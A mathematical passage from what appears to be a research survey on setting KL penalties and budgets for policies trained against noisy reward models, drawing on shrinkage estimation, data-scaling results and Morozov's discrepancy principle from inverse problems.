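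The finite number of responses creates a second difficulty. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that optimises a proxy over a very large set of outcomes. They prove that if the error is independent of the true reward, the first small amount of optimisation raises expected true reward at a rate proportional to the variance of true reward among the reference's options. This holds however little information the proxy carries. But under their other assumptions, a fully optimised agent does much worse than the reference unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information. The crucial assumption is that ordinary behaviour leads to much better outcomes than the typical one the agent could bring about.

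A small example shows how this can happen with independent errors. Let π0 give 99.9% of its probability to 1,000 good responses with a true reward of 1, and the remaining 0.1% to a billion bad ones with a true reward of 0. Responses within each group are equally likely, and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring good response will score about 4.2, and the highest-scoring bad one about 6.1. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on a bad response because there are so many more of them.

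However, a weak constraint is enough to prevent this. Always giving the best-scoring good response requires a KL divergence of about 7 nats, and always giving the best-scoring bad one requires about 28. Switching to the bad response adds 1.9 units of proxy reward and 21 nats of KL divergence, so it improves the regularised objective only when β is below about 0.09. There are also far more than 1,000 plausible paragraph-length answers, which reduces the danger further. But a neural network gives similar scores to similar responses, so the effective number of independent errors may be much smaller than the number of responses. Kwa and colleagues also think that error and true reward are not independent in practice.

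### When closeness has a value of its own

Outside these exceptions, independent error gives no reason to stop lowering β. A designer may still want the policy to stay near π0 for reasons that r doesn't capture, for instance because testers have already examined how π0 behaves. Let β0 be the amount of true reward the designer would give up to save one nat. The designer's real objective is then

E_π[r] − β0·KL(π‖π0),

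and with a perfect reward model the right penalty coefficient would be β0.

With a noisy reward model, the designer has to replace r with its best estimate given the score. This estimate is the posterior mean, the average true reward among responses with that score. By the relation that Gao and colleagues derived, it lies above the overall average by the reliability times the excess in r̂. The objective becomes, up to a constant,

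reliability·E_π[r̂] − β0·KL(π‖π0).

Dividing by the reliability gives the usual penalised objective with

β = β0/reliability = β0·(σ_r² + σ_e²)/σ_r².

When the error varies as much as the true reward, reliability is one half and β should double. The table shows the effect for σ_r = σ_e = 1 and β0 = 0.25.

| Training | β | KL (nats) | True gain | Cost of distance | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
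| On the true reward | 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| On the noisy score, uncorrected | 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| On the noisy score, corrected | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Without the correction, the policy earns the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model, but its KL divergence from π0 is twice as large, and the extra KL penalty cancels the whole benefit. If the error varied more than the true reward, an uncorrected policy would be worse than π0 on the designer's own objective, true reward minus the KL penalty.

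Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. They use it to counter the winner's curse, which is that the option with the highest measured value usually owes part of that value to luck. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts by testing variants, applies shrinkage to each variant separately. The estimated standard deviation of the variants' true effects was 1.88% and the average standard error of the measurements was 3.05%, which implies a reliability of about 0.28. The average effect was 1.02%, so a measured improvement of 10% shrinks to about 3.5%.

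Marklund and colleagues prove that in their model, replacing a proxy with the posterior mean never lowers the expected true reward of a fully optimised policy. If all responses have errors of the same size, this shrinkage multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. Best-of-N and a policy trained under a fixed budget K are then unaffected, and only β has to change. However, a designer who derives K from β0 should lower K, because the best budget is proportional to the reliability (4 nats instead of 8 in the table).

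We can now set the penalty from pairwise accuracy by converting it to a correlation. If r and r̂ are jointly normal and the error is independent of r, the required β is 1.1 times β0 at 90% accuracy, 1.5 times at 80%, 2 times at 75%, 2.9 times at 70% and 10.5 times at 60%. These factors apply to typical random error, and guarding against the worst error of a given size requires a different calculation.

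They also assume that nobody has shrunk the scores already. A reward model trained with strong regularisation may produce something close to the posterior mean, and multiplying β by 2 would correct for the same noise twice. To check, a designer can collect careful ratings of a sample of π0's responses and fit a straight line that predicts the rating from r̂. The slope b estimates the reliability if the error is independent of r, and is close to 1 if the score is already a posterior mean. In both cases the right coefficient is β0/b. Random mistakes in the ratings make the estimated slope less precise but don't bias it.

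### A KL budget that depends on the amount of data

More comparisons reduce random error, so the amount of data ought to affect how far a policy can usefully move. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Beyond that, more data brought higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but they found no clean law for the effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the true gain grows in proportion to

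√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons.

The theory treats post-training as a selection problem. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is relevant with probability p, and the policy has to choose a relevant one. The comparisons are made before anyone knows which prompt will come up. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then gain more than

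σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit in K is the familiar σ√(2K). The limit in M comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. Even with an unlimited KL budget, the policy can at best pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like √(2·log(2pM)).

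To show that a policy can come near this limit, Aouad and colleagues concentrate the comparisons on a small set. With M comparisons one can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and so rank them completely. About p√(2M) of these are relevant to a given prompt. As K and p√(2M) grow, choosing the best of them gives a gain approaching

σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Labelling noise doesn't change the form of the law. Each response in the set takes part in about √(2M) comparisons, so as M grows, the share it wins becomes an accurate guide to its rank. But with few comparisons, noise lowers the gain that the proof guarantees.

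Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM), so doubling the data adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget. If the expression in the lower bound is closer to the truth, doubling adds only 0.35 nats. Aouad and colleagues also claim that the bounds on the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2, but this requires p to be large enough that log(1/p) is small compared with log M. For p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the data limit is 8.7 nats in the upper bound and 2.0 in the lower one, and the corresponding gains differ by a factor of about two.

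Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter language model and split them into 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They repeated the analysis with tilted policies, which they approximated by reweighting the same samples.

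With the smallest proxies and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks across ten values of M, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the larger proxies, the line in √(log M) explained 98.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 97.2% at 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues also tested labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. With these noisy labels, the line in √(log M) still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variance for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies. Tilted policies gave almost the same results as best-of-N throughout.

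This is good evidence that the benefit of more comparisons diminishes roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for √(log M) in particular. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, log M fits almost as well with noiseless labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy ones. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is nearly linear in log M, so the data can hardly distinguish the two. Statistical tests clearly favoured the square root only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

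For someone choosing a KL budget, the bigger limitation is that the fits describe only the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues show how much gold reward the best N achieves for each M, but they don't fit a law for the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. Their search also ended at N = 8,192, or 8.0 nats by the usual formula, so a peak beyond that would have appeared at the edge of the range.

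The theory also does not predict a fall in true reward. In its proofs, the proxy is the posterior mean of the true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. Relaxing the budget therefore cannot reduce the true reward of the optimal policy, which levels off once K passes the limit set by the data. Aouad and colleagues warn that a faster-growing budget risks overoptimisation, but that risk must come from differences between trained reward models and posterior means, which their theory leaves out.

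The experiments also depart from the theory's assumptions. Each training response appeared in only one comparison. In the theory, winning a single comparison raises a response's expected reward by at most σ/√π, or 0.56σ, so no policy could gain more than that from such data, however large M was. The test responses were also new, and the theory allows no learning about responses outside the comparisons. The proxies improved because neural networks generalise from one response to similar ones. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, very good responses were rarer than a normal distribution would imply. So the law seems to hold even when its assumptions fail, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

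Using log(pM) as a budget would require a value for p, which Aouad and colleagues don't measure. They describe it as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. A tenfold error in p shifts the budget by 2.3 nats, as much as a tenfold change in the amount of data. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. If 6 nats is about right with 50,000 comparisons, the theory suggests a budget of between 7.2 and 8.3 nats for 500,000, provided the new comparisons carry over to other prompts as well as the old ones did.

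## What is the discrepancy principle, and does it carry over to policies?

The discrepancy principle sets the strength of regularisation from a known noise level, so that the solution fits the data as loosely as the noise allows. It dates from the 1960s, is usually named after Morozov, and comes from the study of *inverse problems*, in which someone observes an effect and has to work out its cause. In X-ray tomography, for example, detectors record how much each beam weakened passing through a body, and the task is to reconstruct the density at every point inside. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) also gives the examples of sharpening a blurred photograph and inferring a metal rod's initial temperatures from its later ones.

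Many inverse problems are *ill-posed*, meaning a tiny change in the data can change the solution enormously. For example, heat evens out as it spreads along a rod, so very different starting temperatures lead to nearly the same later ones. A small error in measuring the later temperatures can therefore make the reconstructed starting temperatures very wrong.

### Tikhonov regularisation and Morozov's rule

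Write the data as d = Ax + noise, where x is the unknown cause, A is a known linear operation, and the noise has length at most δ. Tikhonov regularisation chooses the x that minimises

‖Ax − d‖² + α·‖x‖².

The parameter α does the job that β does for a policy. If A simply multiplies the i-th entry of x by a number σᵢ, the minimiser is

xᵢ = σᵢ·dᵢ/(σᵢ² + α),

whereas plain inversion gives dᵢ/σᵢ. Where σᵢ² is much larger than α, the two nearly agree. Where σᵢ² is much smaller, plain inversion multiplies the noise by the large number 1/σᵢ, and Tikhonov regularisation pulls the entry towards zero instead. A larger α suppresses more noise, but also more of the true x.

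Morozov's rule chooses α using the *residual* ‖Ax − d‖, the distance between the data and what the solution predicts. It takes the largest α for which the residual is at most τδ, where τ ≥ 1 is a safety factor. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) justify this by pointing out that when the noise has length δ, even the true x has a residual of δ, so it is unreasonable to demand a smaller one from an estimate. In practice, one starts with a large α and lowers it step by step until the residual is at most τδ.

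The same test can stop an iterative algorithm that would eventually fit the data exactly. In *Morozov's Principle for the Augmented Lagrangian Method Applied to Linear Inverse Problems* (2010), Frick, Lorenz and Resmerita stop at the first iterate whose residual falls below τδ, where τ > 1. They prove that such an iterate always exists and that the method converges to a correct solution as δ goes to zero. Their result covers convex penalties in general, including ones that favour sparse solutions or images with sharp edges, so the principle isn't limited to penalties on the squared length of x.

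For Tikhonov regularisation, Morozov's rule, which chooses α through the residual, guarantees an error that shrinks at best like √δ. Someone who knew how smooth the true solution was could choose α to achieve δ^{2/3}, but Morozov's rule needs only δ and the data.

### An example with two unknowns

Suppose A leaves the first entry of x unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1. If the true x is (1, 1), the noiseless data are (1, 0.1). The table applies the rule with τ = 1 in three cases.

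| Data | Assumed δ | α | Solution from the rule | Plain inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.01 | (0.99, 1.0) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.11 | (0.90, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.0005 | (1.0, 1.9) | (1, 2) |

In the top row, noise has raised the second measurement by 0.1. Plain inversion multiplies that error by 10, which doubles the second entry of the solution. At α = 0.01, the residual is about 0.1, almost all of it in the second measurement, and the solution is nearly perfect.

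The middle row has noise of the same size in the opposite direction, and the rule does slightly worse than plain inversion. The second measurement is zero, so the second entry is zero at every α. The rule can therefore only bring the residual up to 0.1 by raising α until it shrinks the first entry, which was already correct. δ gives the length of the noise but not its direction, and the near-perfect answer in the top row depended on a lucky direction.

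No other method could avoid this kind of failure. Suppose the data were (1, 0.1). With δ = 0.1, the true solution's second entry could be anything from 0 to 2, so any estimate would be wrong by at least 1 at one of these extremes. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* proves more generally that convergence can be arbitrarily slow without some assumption about the true solution, so δ alone gives no bound on the error.

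In the bottom row, the 0.1 is a bias that the instrument always adds to the second measurement. The estimate of δ comes from the scatter of repeated readings, which is only 0.01, so the rule fits the data to within 0.01 and reproduces nearly the whole bias, with a second entry of 1.9. Averaging more readings would reduce the scatter and bring the second entry even closer to 2. The remedy is to include the bias in δ, much as *Tensor-Based Reduced-Order Modeling for Optimization-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) combines measurement noise with the known error of an approximate simulator, but this requires an estimate of the bias.

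Raising the safety factor τ to 1.5 in the top row increases α to 0.028 and lowers the second entry from 1.0 to 0.53.

### Why the noise level must be known

In the example, the data (1, 0.2) could come from x = (1, 2) without noise or from x = (1, 1) with noise of 0.1. A rule that chooses α from the data alone has to give the same α in both cases.

Bakushinskii turned this ambiguity into a theorem in 1985. Call a rule convergent if its error vanishes as δ goes to zero, for every true solution and every possible noise of length at most δ. He proved that a convergent rule can ignore δ only if the exact inverse is continuous, meaning that small changes in the data cause small changes in the solution. The proof is short:

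1. Suppose a convergent rule uses only the data, and give it noiseless data. These count as data with noise level δ for every δ, however small, so the rule has to return the exact solution.
2. The rule therefore agrees with the exact inverse on all noiseless data.
3. Now take noiseless data d₁, d₂, … that approach d. They also count as noisy versions of d, with noise that goes to zero, so the rule's answers have to approach the exact solution for d.
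4. By step 2, those answers are the exact solutions for d₁, d₂, …. So the exact inverse is continuous, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is ill-posed.

The theorem doesn't rule out data-only rules when there are finitely many unknowns, because a linear inverse is then always continuous, but the rules' guarantees get worse as the number of unknowns grows. The theorem also concerns the worst possible noise. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* explains that random errors usually don't resemble data that any x could have produced, and that several popular data-only rules converge under this assumption. These rules use the residual to approximate the noise level.

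Repeated measurement is another way to deal with an unknown noise level. *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018) averages several measurements of the same quantity, estimates the noise level from their spread, and uses both in an ordinary regularisation method. As the number of measurements grows, this achieves the best possible convergence rate with high probability, whatever the distribution of the noise. But repetition estimates only the noise that varies between measurements, so the bias in the bottom row of the table would remain.

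*Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) points out that Ivanov's method, which finds the best fit among solutions below a certain size, converges without knowledge of the noise level δ if one knows an upper bound on the size of the true solution. For a policy, the equivalent would be knowing in advance how far, in nats, a good policy is from π0.

### Recent guarantees for gradient descent and neural networks

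The classical theorems cover algorithms that use all the data at every step. Machine learning mostly uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each step from a small random part of the data, so the residual fluctuates. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* that Morozov's rule still works in this setting for linear problems. On average, the algorithm learns the directions that A preserves well first and those that amplify noise last, so stopping at the right time keeps most of the signal and little of the noise.

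They bound the root-mean-square error at the stopping time by a constant times δ^{2s/(2s+1)}, where s measures the smoothness of the true solution. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case if A has a direction of roughly the critical strength and no small group of data points dominates. At s = 1/4, the exponent is 1/3, so halving the noise reduces the bound by about 21%. The rule can be applied without knowing s, and the expected number of steps is at most a constant multiple of the number that someone who knew s would choose. However, the theorem holds only for s below a limit that is always less than 1/2.

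The safety factor τ matters more with random steps. They keep the residual above the level it would otherwise reach, so τ must exceed 1 by a margin that depends on the step size. Under the paper's assumptions, any τ above 4/3 is enough. In simulations, Jahn and colleagues found that a factor barely above 1 could delay stopping considerably or prevent it.

Fitting a function to noisy examples raises another difficulty for the rule, because the residual is itself noisy. With n examples and normal noise, even the true function's mean squared residual differs from the noise variance σ² by a relative amount of about √(2/n), or 1.4% for 10,000 examples. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, explain that this limits how quickly any rule based on the raw residual can improve with more data. The remedy is to smooth the residual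 before comparing it with the correspondingly smoothed noise level. But a poor choice of smoothing can stop training too early, so they require the residual to pass the test at several levels of smoothing at once.

This rule provably gives the best possible learning rates for kernel methods, which are linear in a fixed set of features. The result extends to neural networks so wide that their internal features hardly change during training, and the procedure also chooses the width. The noise variance must be known or estimated from the data. Both papers deal with squared error, and neither covers the case where a pretrained language model learns new features from pairwise comparisons, which is how developers usually build reward models.

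### Stopping the training of a reward model

Fitting a reward model is nevertheless close to the problem Morozov's rule was designed for. The labels are noisy data, the training loss acts as the residual, and a large network can keep reducing the loss by memorising wrong labels. *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (2020) applies the rule to kernel regression by stopping when the training residual matches the noise variance, or at a maximum number of steps if that comes first. When the labels are comparisons, the equivalent threshold is the true reward's average loss on those labels.

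We can derive this threshold from annotators' disagreement. The usual loss for a pair is −log of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. If annotators choose the worse response with probability q, a model that knows the true probabilities has an expected loss of

−q·log q − (1 − q)·log(1 − q).

Suppose q is the same for every pair. By the earlier conversion, 75% agreement between annotators means a q of about 15%, which puts the floor at 0.42 nats. With 60% agreement (q of about 28%), the floor is 0.59 nats. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. So with 75% agreement, a developer would stop training when the loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.42.

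The agreement rate alone doesn't determine the floor, because q varies between pairs. An agreement rate of 75% could also arise if annotators were unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half, which would give a floor of 0.35. For 75% agreement the floor can lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.42, and for 60% agreement between 0.55 and 0.59. Collecting several labels per pair would narrow the range by showing how disagreement varies. Sampling noise matters less. With 10,000 pairs and q = 15%, the true reward's average loss on the training labels has a standard deviation of 0.006.

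Reaching the floor does not prove that the model has learned the true reward, because a network that misses some real preferences can make up the difference by memorising some of the wrong labels. Developers can avoid needing the noise level by stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons starts to rise. Nguyen and Mücke object that a held-out set leaves less data for training and gives unreliable estimates when it is small. The discrepancy principle is therefore most attractive when comparisons are scarce and many of them have several labels.

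Neither method stops the model from learning a bias that annotators share. This is the same case as the bottom row of the table, with annotators in place of the instrument. Morozov's rule can limit the random error that a reward model learns from its labels, but the remaining error will still affect the policy.

### From solutions to policies

There appears to be no published use of Morozov's rule to set a policy's KL penalty, so the derivation below seems to be untested. It starts from the three ways to regularise an inverse problem that *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* (2012) describes, each of which has a counterpart for policies.

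| Form | Inverse problem | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty (Tikhonov) | minimise the misfit plus α times the size of x | maximise mean proxy reward minus β·KL |
| Budget (Ivanov) | minimise the misfit, with a limit on the size of x | maximise mean proxy reward, with KL ≤ K |
| Tolerance (Morozov) | find the smallest x with a residual of at most τδ | find the policy closest to π0 whose mean proxy reward is within τδ of the maximum |

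The "size" of x can also be its distance from a reference solution, as in *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions* (2018), which is closer to the role of KL divergence. The three forms give the same solutions when the misfit and the penalty are both convex, apart from degenerate cases. *Nested Bregman Iterations for Decomposition Problems* (2024) gives the conversion between the penalty and tolerance forms. Over all possible policies, KL is convex and mean proxy reward is linear, so the policy closest to π0 within the tolerance is a tilted policy. Its β is set so that mean proxy reward equals the maximum minus τδ. If π0 already meets the tolerance, the rule leaves it unchanged. A neural network's weights affect its policy nonlinearly, so the three forms can give different results in training.

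To prove a guarantee, we need a uniform bound: |e(y)| ≤ δ for every response y. Fix a prompt, let r_max be the highest true reward of any response, and let r̂_max be the highest proxy reward. The response with true reward r_max has a proxy reward of at least r_max − δ, so

r̂_max ≥ r_max − δ.

The rule's policy π has a mean proxy reward of at least r̂_max − τδ, and its mean true reward is at most δ lower than its mean proxy reward. Therefore

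E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − δ ≥ r̂_max − (1 + τ)δ ≥ r_max − (2 + τ)δ.

The policy's mean true reward is within (2 + τ)δ of the best possible. Plain maximisation of the proxy is the case τ = 0, where the gap is at most 2δ. We can't improve the bound. Suppose π0 almost always gives a response that scores τδ below the maximum and is overrated by δ, while the top-scoring response is underrated by δ. The rule then stays at π0, whose mean true reward is almost (2 + τ)δ below the best possible.

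So the rule's guarantee on true reward is worse than the guarantee for no regularisation, but its policy stays closer to π0. Let P be the total probability that π0 gives to responses scoring within τδ of the maximum. Restricting π0 to those responses and renormalising gives a policy that meets the tolerance and is log(1/P) nats from π0. The rule's policy is at least as close. For example, suppose the top-scoring response has a probability of one in a billion under π0, and all responses within δ of it have a combined probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always gives the top response is 20.7 nats from π0, while the rule's policy with τ = 1 is at most 6.9 nats away.

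This saves at least 13.8 nats and weakens the guarantee from 2δ to 3δ. Suppose the designer values closeness for its own sake, as in the previous section, and would give up β0 units of true reward to save a nat. Then the exchange improves the overall guarantee when β0 is more than about 0.07δ. If the designer does not value closeness for its own sake and the uniform bound holds, there is no reason to prefer the rule's policy.

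The natural tolerance is also larger for a policy than for an inverse problem. The true solution of an inverse problem has a residual of at most δ, but the response with the highest true reward can score up to 2δ below the maximum, because the reward model may underrate it by δ and overrate the top-scoring response by δ. To be sure that the tolerance includes the best policy, a designer would need τ = 2, which would weaken the guarantee to 4δ.

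### What the rule does in the three-response example

In the example from the first section, π0 gives three responses with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their proxy rewards are (0, 1, 2), and the third is overrated by 1.5. The uniform bound is therefore δ = 1.5. With τ = 1, the policy needs a mean proxy reward of at least 0.5. The reference policy already has 0.70, so the rule leaves it untrained. The guarantee places its mean true reward within 4.5 of the best possible, which is useless because the true rewards range only from 0 to 1.

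If the designer instead used the root-mean-square error of 0.67 as δ, the proof would no longer apply. The rule would then require a mean proxy reward of 1.33, which corresponds to a β of about 1.04 and a distance of 0.30 nats. The policy's mean true reward would be 0.55, close to the 0.57 of the best tilted policy.

This success was lucky, as was the result in the top row of the earlier table. If the third response were underrated by 1.5 instead, the rule would select the same policy. That policy's mean true reward would be 2.10, while always giving the third response would earn 3.50.

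### A policy has no residual

Policy optimisation has no equivalent of a residual, which is the deeper obstacle to carrying the discrepancy principle over. In an inverse problem, the residual is the gap between a solution's predictions and the measurements. Once it falls below the noise level, further reductions probably come from fitting noise, so the residual indicates when to stop. When a developer fits a reward model, the labels serve as the measurements.

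Policy training no longer uses the labels. In the derivation, the shortfall, r̂_max − E_π[r̂], replaces the residual. It decreases to zero as β decreases, whether the reward model is perfect or badly wrong. In the three-response example, the shortfall at each β is the same in both versions, but the truly best policy has a shortfall of 1 when the third response is overrated and 0 when it is underrated. We therefore can't tell from the scores where true reward starts to fall.

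Physicists use a related entropy penalty in the maximum entropy method, which reconstructs a spectrum from noisy simulation data while keeping it close to a default guess. *Connecting Tikhonov regularization to the maximum entropy method for the analytic continuation* (2022) discusses the discrepancy principle for this method and shows that α is the ratio of two gradients at the solution, much as β is the slope of proxy reward against KL. The difficulty for policies is the check against data rather than the use of entropy. The maximum entropy method checks the spectrum against the simulation data, but an equivalent check for a policy would need new measurements of true reward on the policy's own responses. Some stopping rules use such measurements.

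The shortfall also depends on r̂_max, which is hard to find. Sampling from π0 will usually underestimate it, because the highest score may belong to a response that π0 almost never gives. An underestimate makes the rule more cautious than intended. Finding the true maximum can be worse, because the response with the highest score is the one most likely to have a large error.

The reward model in the earlier example is exact except on one response, which π0 gives once in a million draws and the model overrates by 100, so its root-mean-square error is 0.1. With δ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the rule requires a mean proxy reward within 0.1 of the maximum, which is about 100. The tolerance was meant to limit exploitation of the error, but the policy can only meet it here by giving the overrated response almost every time, which puts its KL divergence from π0 at nearly 14 nats.

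This conflicts with the usual reason for a KL penalty, which is to keep the policy near the region where the reward model was trained (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A designer could apply the rule using the highest mean proxy reward within a fixed distance of π0, but would then have to choose that distance, which is the KL budget the rule was meant to determine.

A uniform bound of δ on the error would prevent this failure, because r̂_max could then exceed the best true reward by at most δ. But the failure can still occur when only the average error is small, such as the mean squared error that Tang and colleagues use. A guarantee for a real reward model therefore has to start from an average error and account for how far the policy moves from the responses on which that error was measured.

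## How strong a penalty does a known average error justify?

A policy's gain in true reward over π0 is its gain in proxy reward minus its gain in error:

E_π[r] − E_π0[r] = (E_π[r̂] − E_π0[r̂]) − (E_π[e] − E_π0[e]).

The designer can measure the gain in proxy reward by sampling from both policies. The increase in error is unknown, but the designer can use the known average error to bound it in terms of the policy's distance from π0. The proxy gain minus this bound is a guaranteed gain in true reward, and the error justifies the penalty that maximises this guaranteed gain.

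### Two limits on the gain in error

Suppose the designer knows only the variance of e under π0. Let w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be the factor by which the policy changes a response's probability. This factor averages one under π0, so the gain in error is the covariance of w and e under π0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations:

E_π[e] − E_π0[e] ≤ √(Var(e)·χ²), where χ² = E_π0[(w − 1)²].

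χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π0. It also equals E_π[w] − 1, so it averages w, whereas KL averages log w. Some papers include a factor of one half, which the figures below omit. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response overrated by 100, raising its probability to one in a hundred gives a KL of 0.08 nats but a χ² of 100. The error has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the limit is 0.1 × √100 = 1.0. The policy's average error rises by exactly this amount, so no smaller limit could hold for every error with that variance.

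A limit in terms of KL requires knowledge of the tails. Say that the error has scale s if, for every t > 0,

E_π0[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ exp(t²s²/2),

where ē is the mean error under π0. For normal errors, s is the standard deviation. For errors confined to an interval, s is at most half its width. The condition is stricter than having light tails in the sense used so far, since an exponential distribution has light tails but no finite s.

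The first section showed that E_π[r̂] − β·KL never exceeds β·log Z. The same inequality holds with any other function in place of r̂, so we can apply it to e − ē with any b > 0 in place of β:

E_π[e] − ē ≤ b·K + b·log E_π0[exp((e − ē)/b)] ≤ b·K + s²/(2b),

where K is the policy's KL divergence. The right-hand side is smallest at b = s/√(2K), which gives

E_π[e] − E_π0[e] ≤ s√(2K).

Knowing the tails of the error makes the limit on the gain in error much tighter. KL never exceeds log(1 + χ²), so a policy 8 nats from π0 has a χ² of at least e⁸ − 1, or 2,980. If we know only that the standard deviation is 1, the limit is therefore at least 55, compared with 4 if we know the tails and s = 1.

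### The β that follows from a known scale

At a distance of K nats, the highest possible proxy reward is V(K), so the largest guaranteed gain is

V(K) − V(0) − s√(2K).

At an interior maximum, the slope of V equals the slope of s√(2K), which is s/√(2K). The slope of V is β, and therefore

β = s/√(2K).

If s = 0.5 and the policy ends up K = 8 nats from π0, β should be 0.125. Since K depends on β, a designer would train with some β, measure K, and raise β if it is below s/√(2K).

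The formula only helps if V bends in the right way. For normally distributed proxy rewards with standard deviation σ̂, the proxy gain is σ̂√(2K), and the guaranteed gain is

(σ̂ − s)·√(2K).

If σ̂ exceeds s, this quantity grows without limit and the best β is zero. If σ̂ is below s, the quantity is negative at every distance and the best policy is π0. Independent error is always the first case, because then σ̂² = σ_r² + s². This agrees with the earlier finding that such error does not justify a stronger constraint.

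Real rewards have a ceiling, so V flattens and the maximum can lie in between. In the three-response example with the third response overrated by 1.5, s is about 0.70 and σ̂ is 0.78. The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.12, where β ≈ 0.53 and the policy is 0.86 nats from π0. The actual gain there is 0.17, almost the most that any tilted policy achieves. But a designer who knew only s would choose the same β if the third response were underrated by 1.5, and would get a mean true reward of 2.91 when 3.50 was available.

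Another problem is that the rule depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the reward model's score is a posterior mean, which is safe to optimise as far as the expected true reward is concerned. Then σ̂ = ρσ_r, and the standard deviation of the error is s = σ_r√(1 − ρ²). The rule would therefore forbid any training when ρ² is below one half, which with normal rewards means whenever pairwise accuracy is below 75%. The errors of such a model are large mainly because its scores are deliberately compressed towards the average, which does not change their ranking.

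### The set of errors that a given β covers

The KL penalty has another interpretation, which needs no value for s. For a given β, consider every error that satisfies

E_π0[exp(e/β)] ≤ 1.

By the inequality above with b = β, every error in this set has a mean of at most β·KL(π‖π0) under π. The error e = β·log(π/π0) is in the set and reaches this bound. So the penalised objective E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π0) is the lowest mean true reward that π can have when the error may be any member of the set. The tilted policy maximises this worst-case mean reward.

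The worst error for the tilted policy is r̂ − β·log Z. Subtracting it from r̂ leaves a true reward of β·log Z for every response. Every policy would then earn the same true reward, so the designer would have lost nothing by choosing the tilted one. In the three-response example at β = 1, the worst errors are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

The set grows with β. For a single response with probability p under π0, the condition requires p·exp(e/β) ≤ 1, so the largest overrating it can contain is

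β·log(1/p).

At β = 0.1, KL regularisation protects against an overrating of at most 1.4 on a one-in-a-million response. Protecting against an overrating of 100 on the same response would require β of about 7.2. A root-mean-square error of ε allows an overrating of ε/√p on a response with probability p, which is 1,000ε for this response. The overrating that KL regularisation protects against grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity, while the overrating that a known mean squared error allows grows with the square root, so no single β is enough for all responses.

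If we choose β as the size of a set of errors, we also have to account for the average error. An error that averages zero under π0 but varies between responses is never in the set, because the exponential function curves upwards. It enters only after we subtract a constant, which lowers the guaranteed true reward by the same amount. For normal errors, the constant is s²/(2β). A smaller β therefore lowers the guaranteed reward more for the error's spread, while a larger β lowers it more for each nat of KL divergence. Minimising the total reduction gives β = s/√(2K) again.

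### When the correlation is known

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty from the correlation ρ between r̂ and r under π0, which removes the problem of scale. We can reach their result by fitting a straight line that predicts r̂ from r:

r̂ = constant + a·r + u, with a = ρσ̂/σ_r.

The remainder u is uncorrelated with r under π0 and has a standard deviation of σ̂√(1 − ρ²). A policy's proxy gain is a times its true gain plus its gain in u. Applying the χ² limit to u and dividing by a gives their theorem:

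true gain/σ_r ≥ (1/ρ)·[proxy gain/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

To make the right-hand side as large as possible, the designer maximises

E_π[r̂] − λ·√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1 − ρ²).

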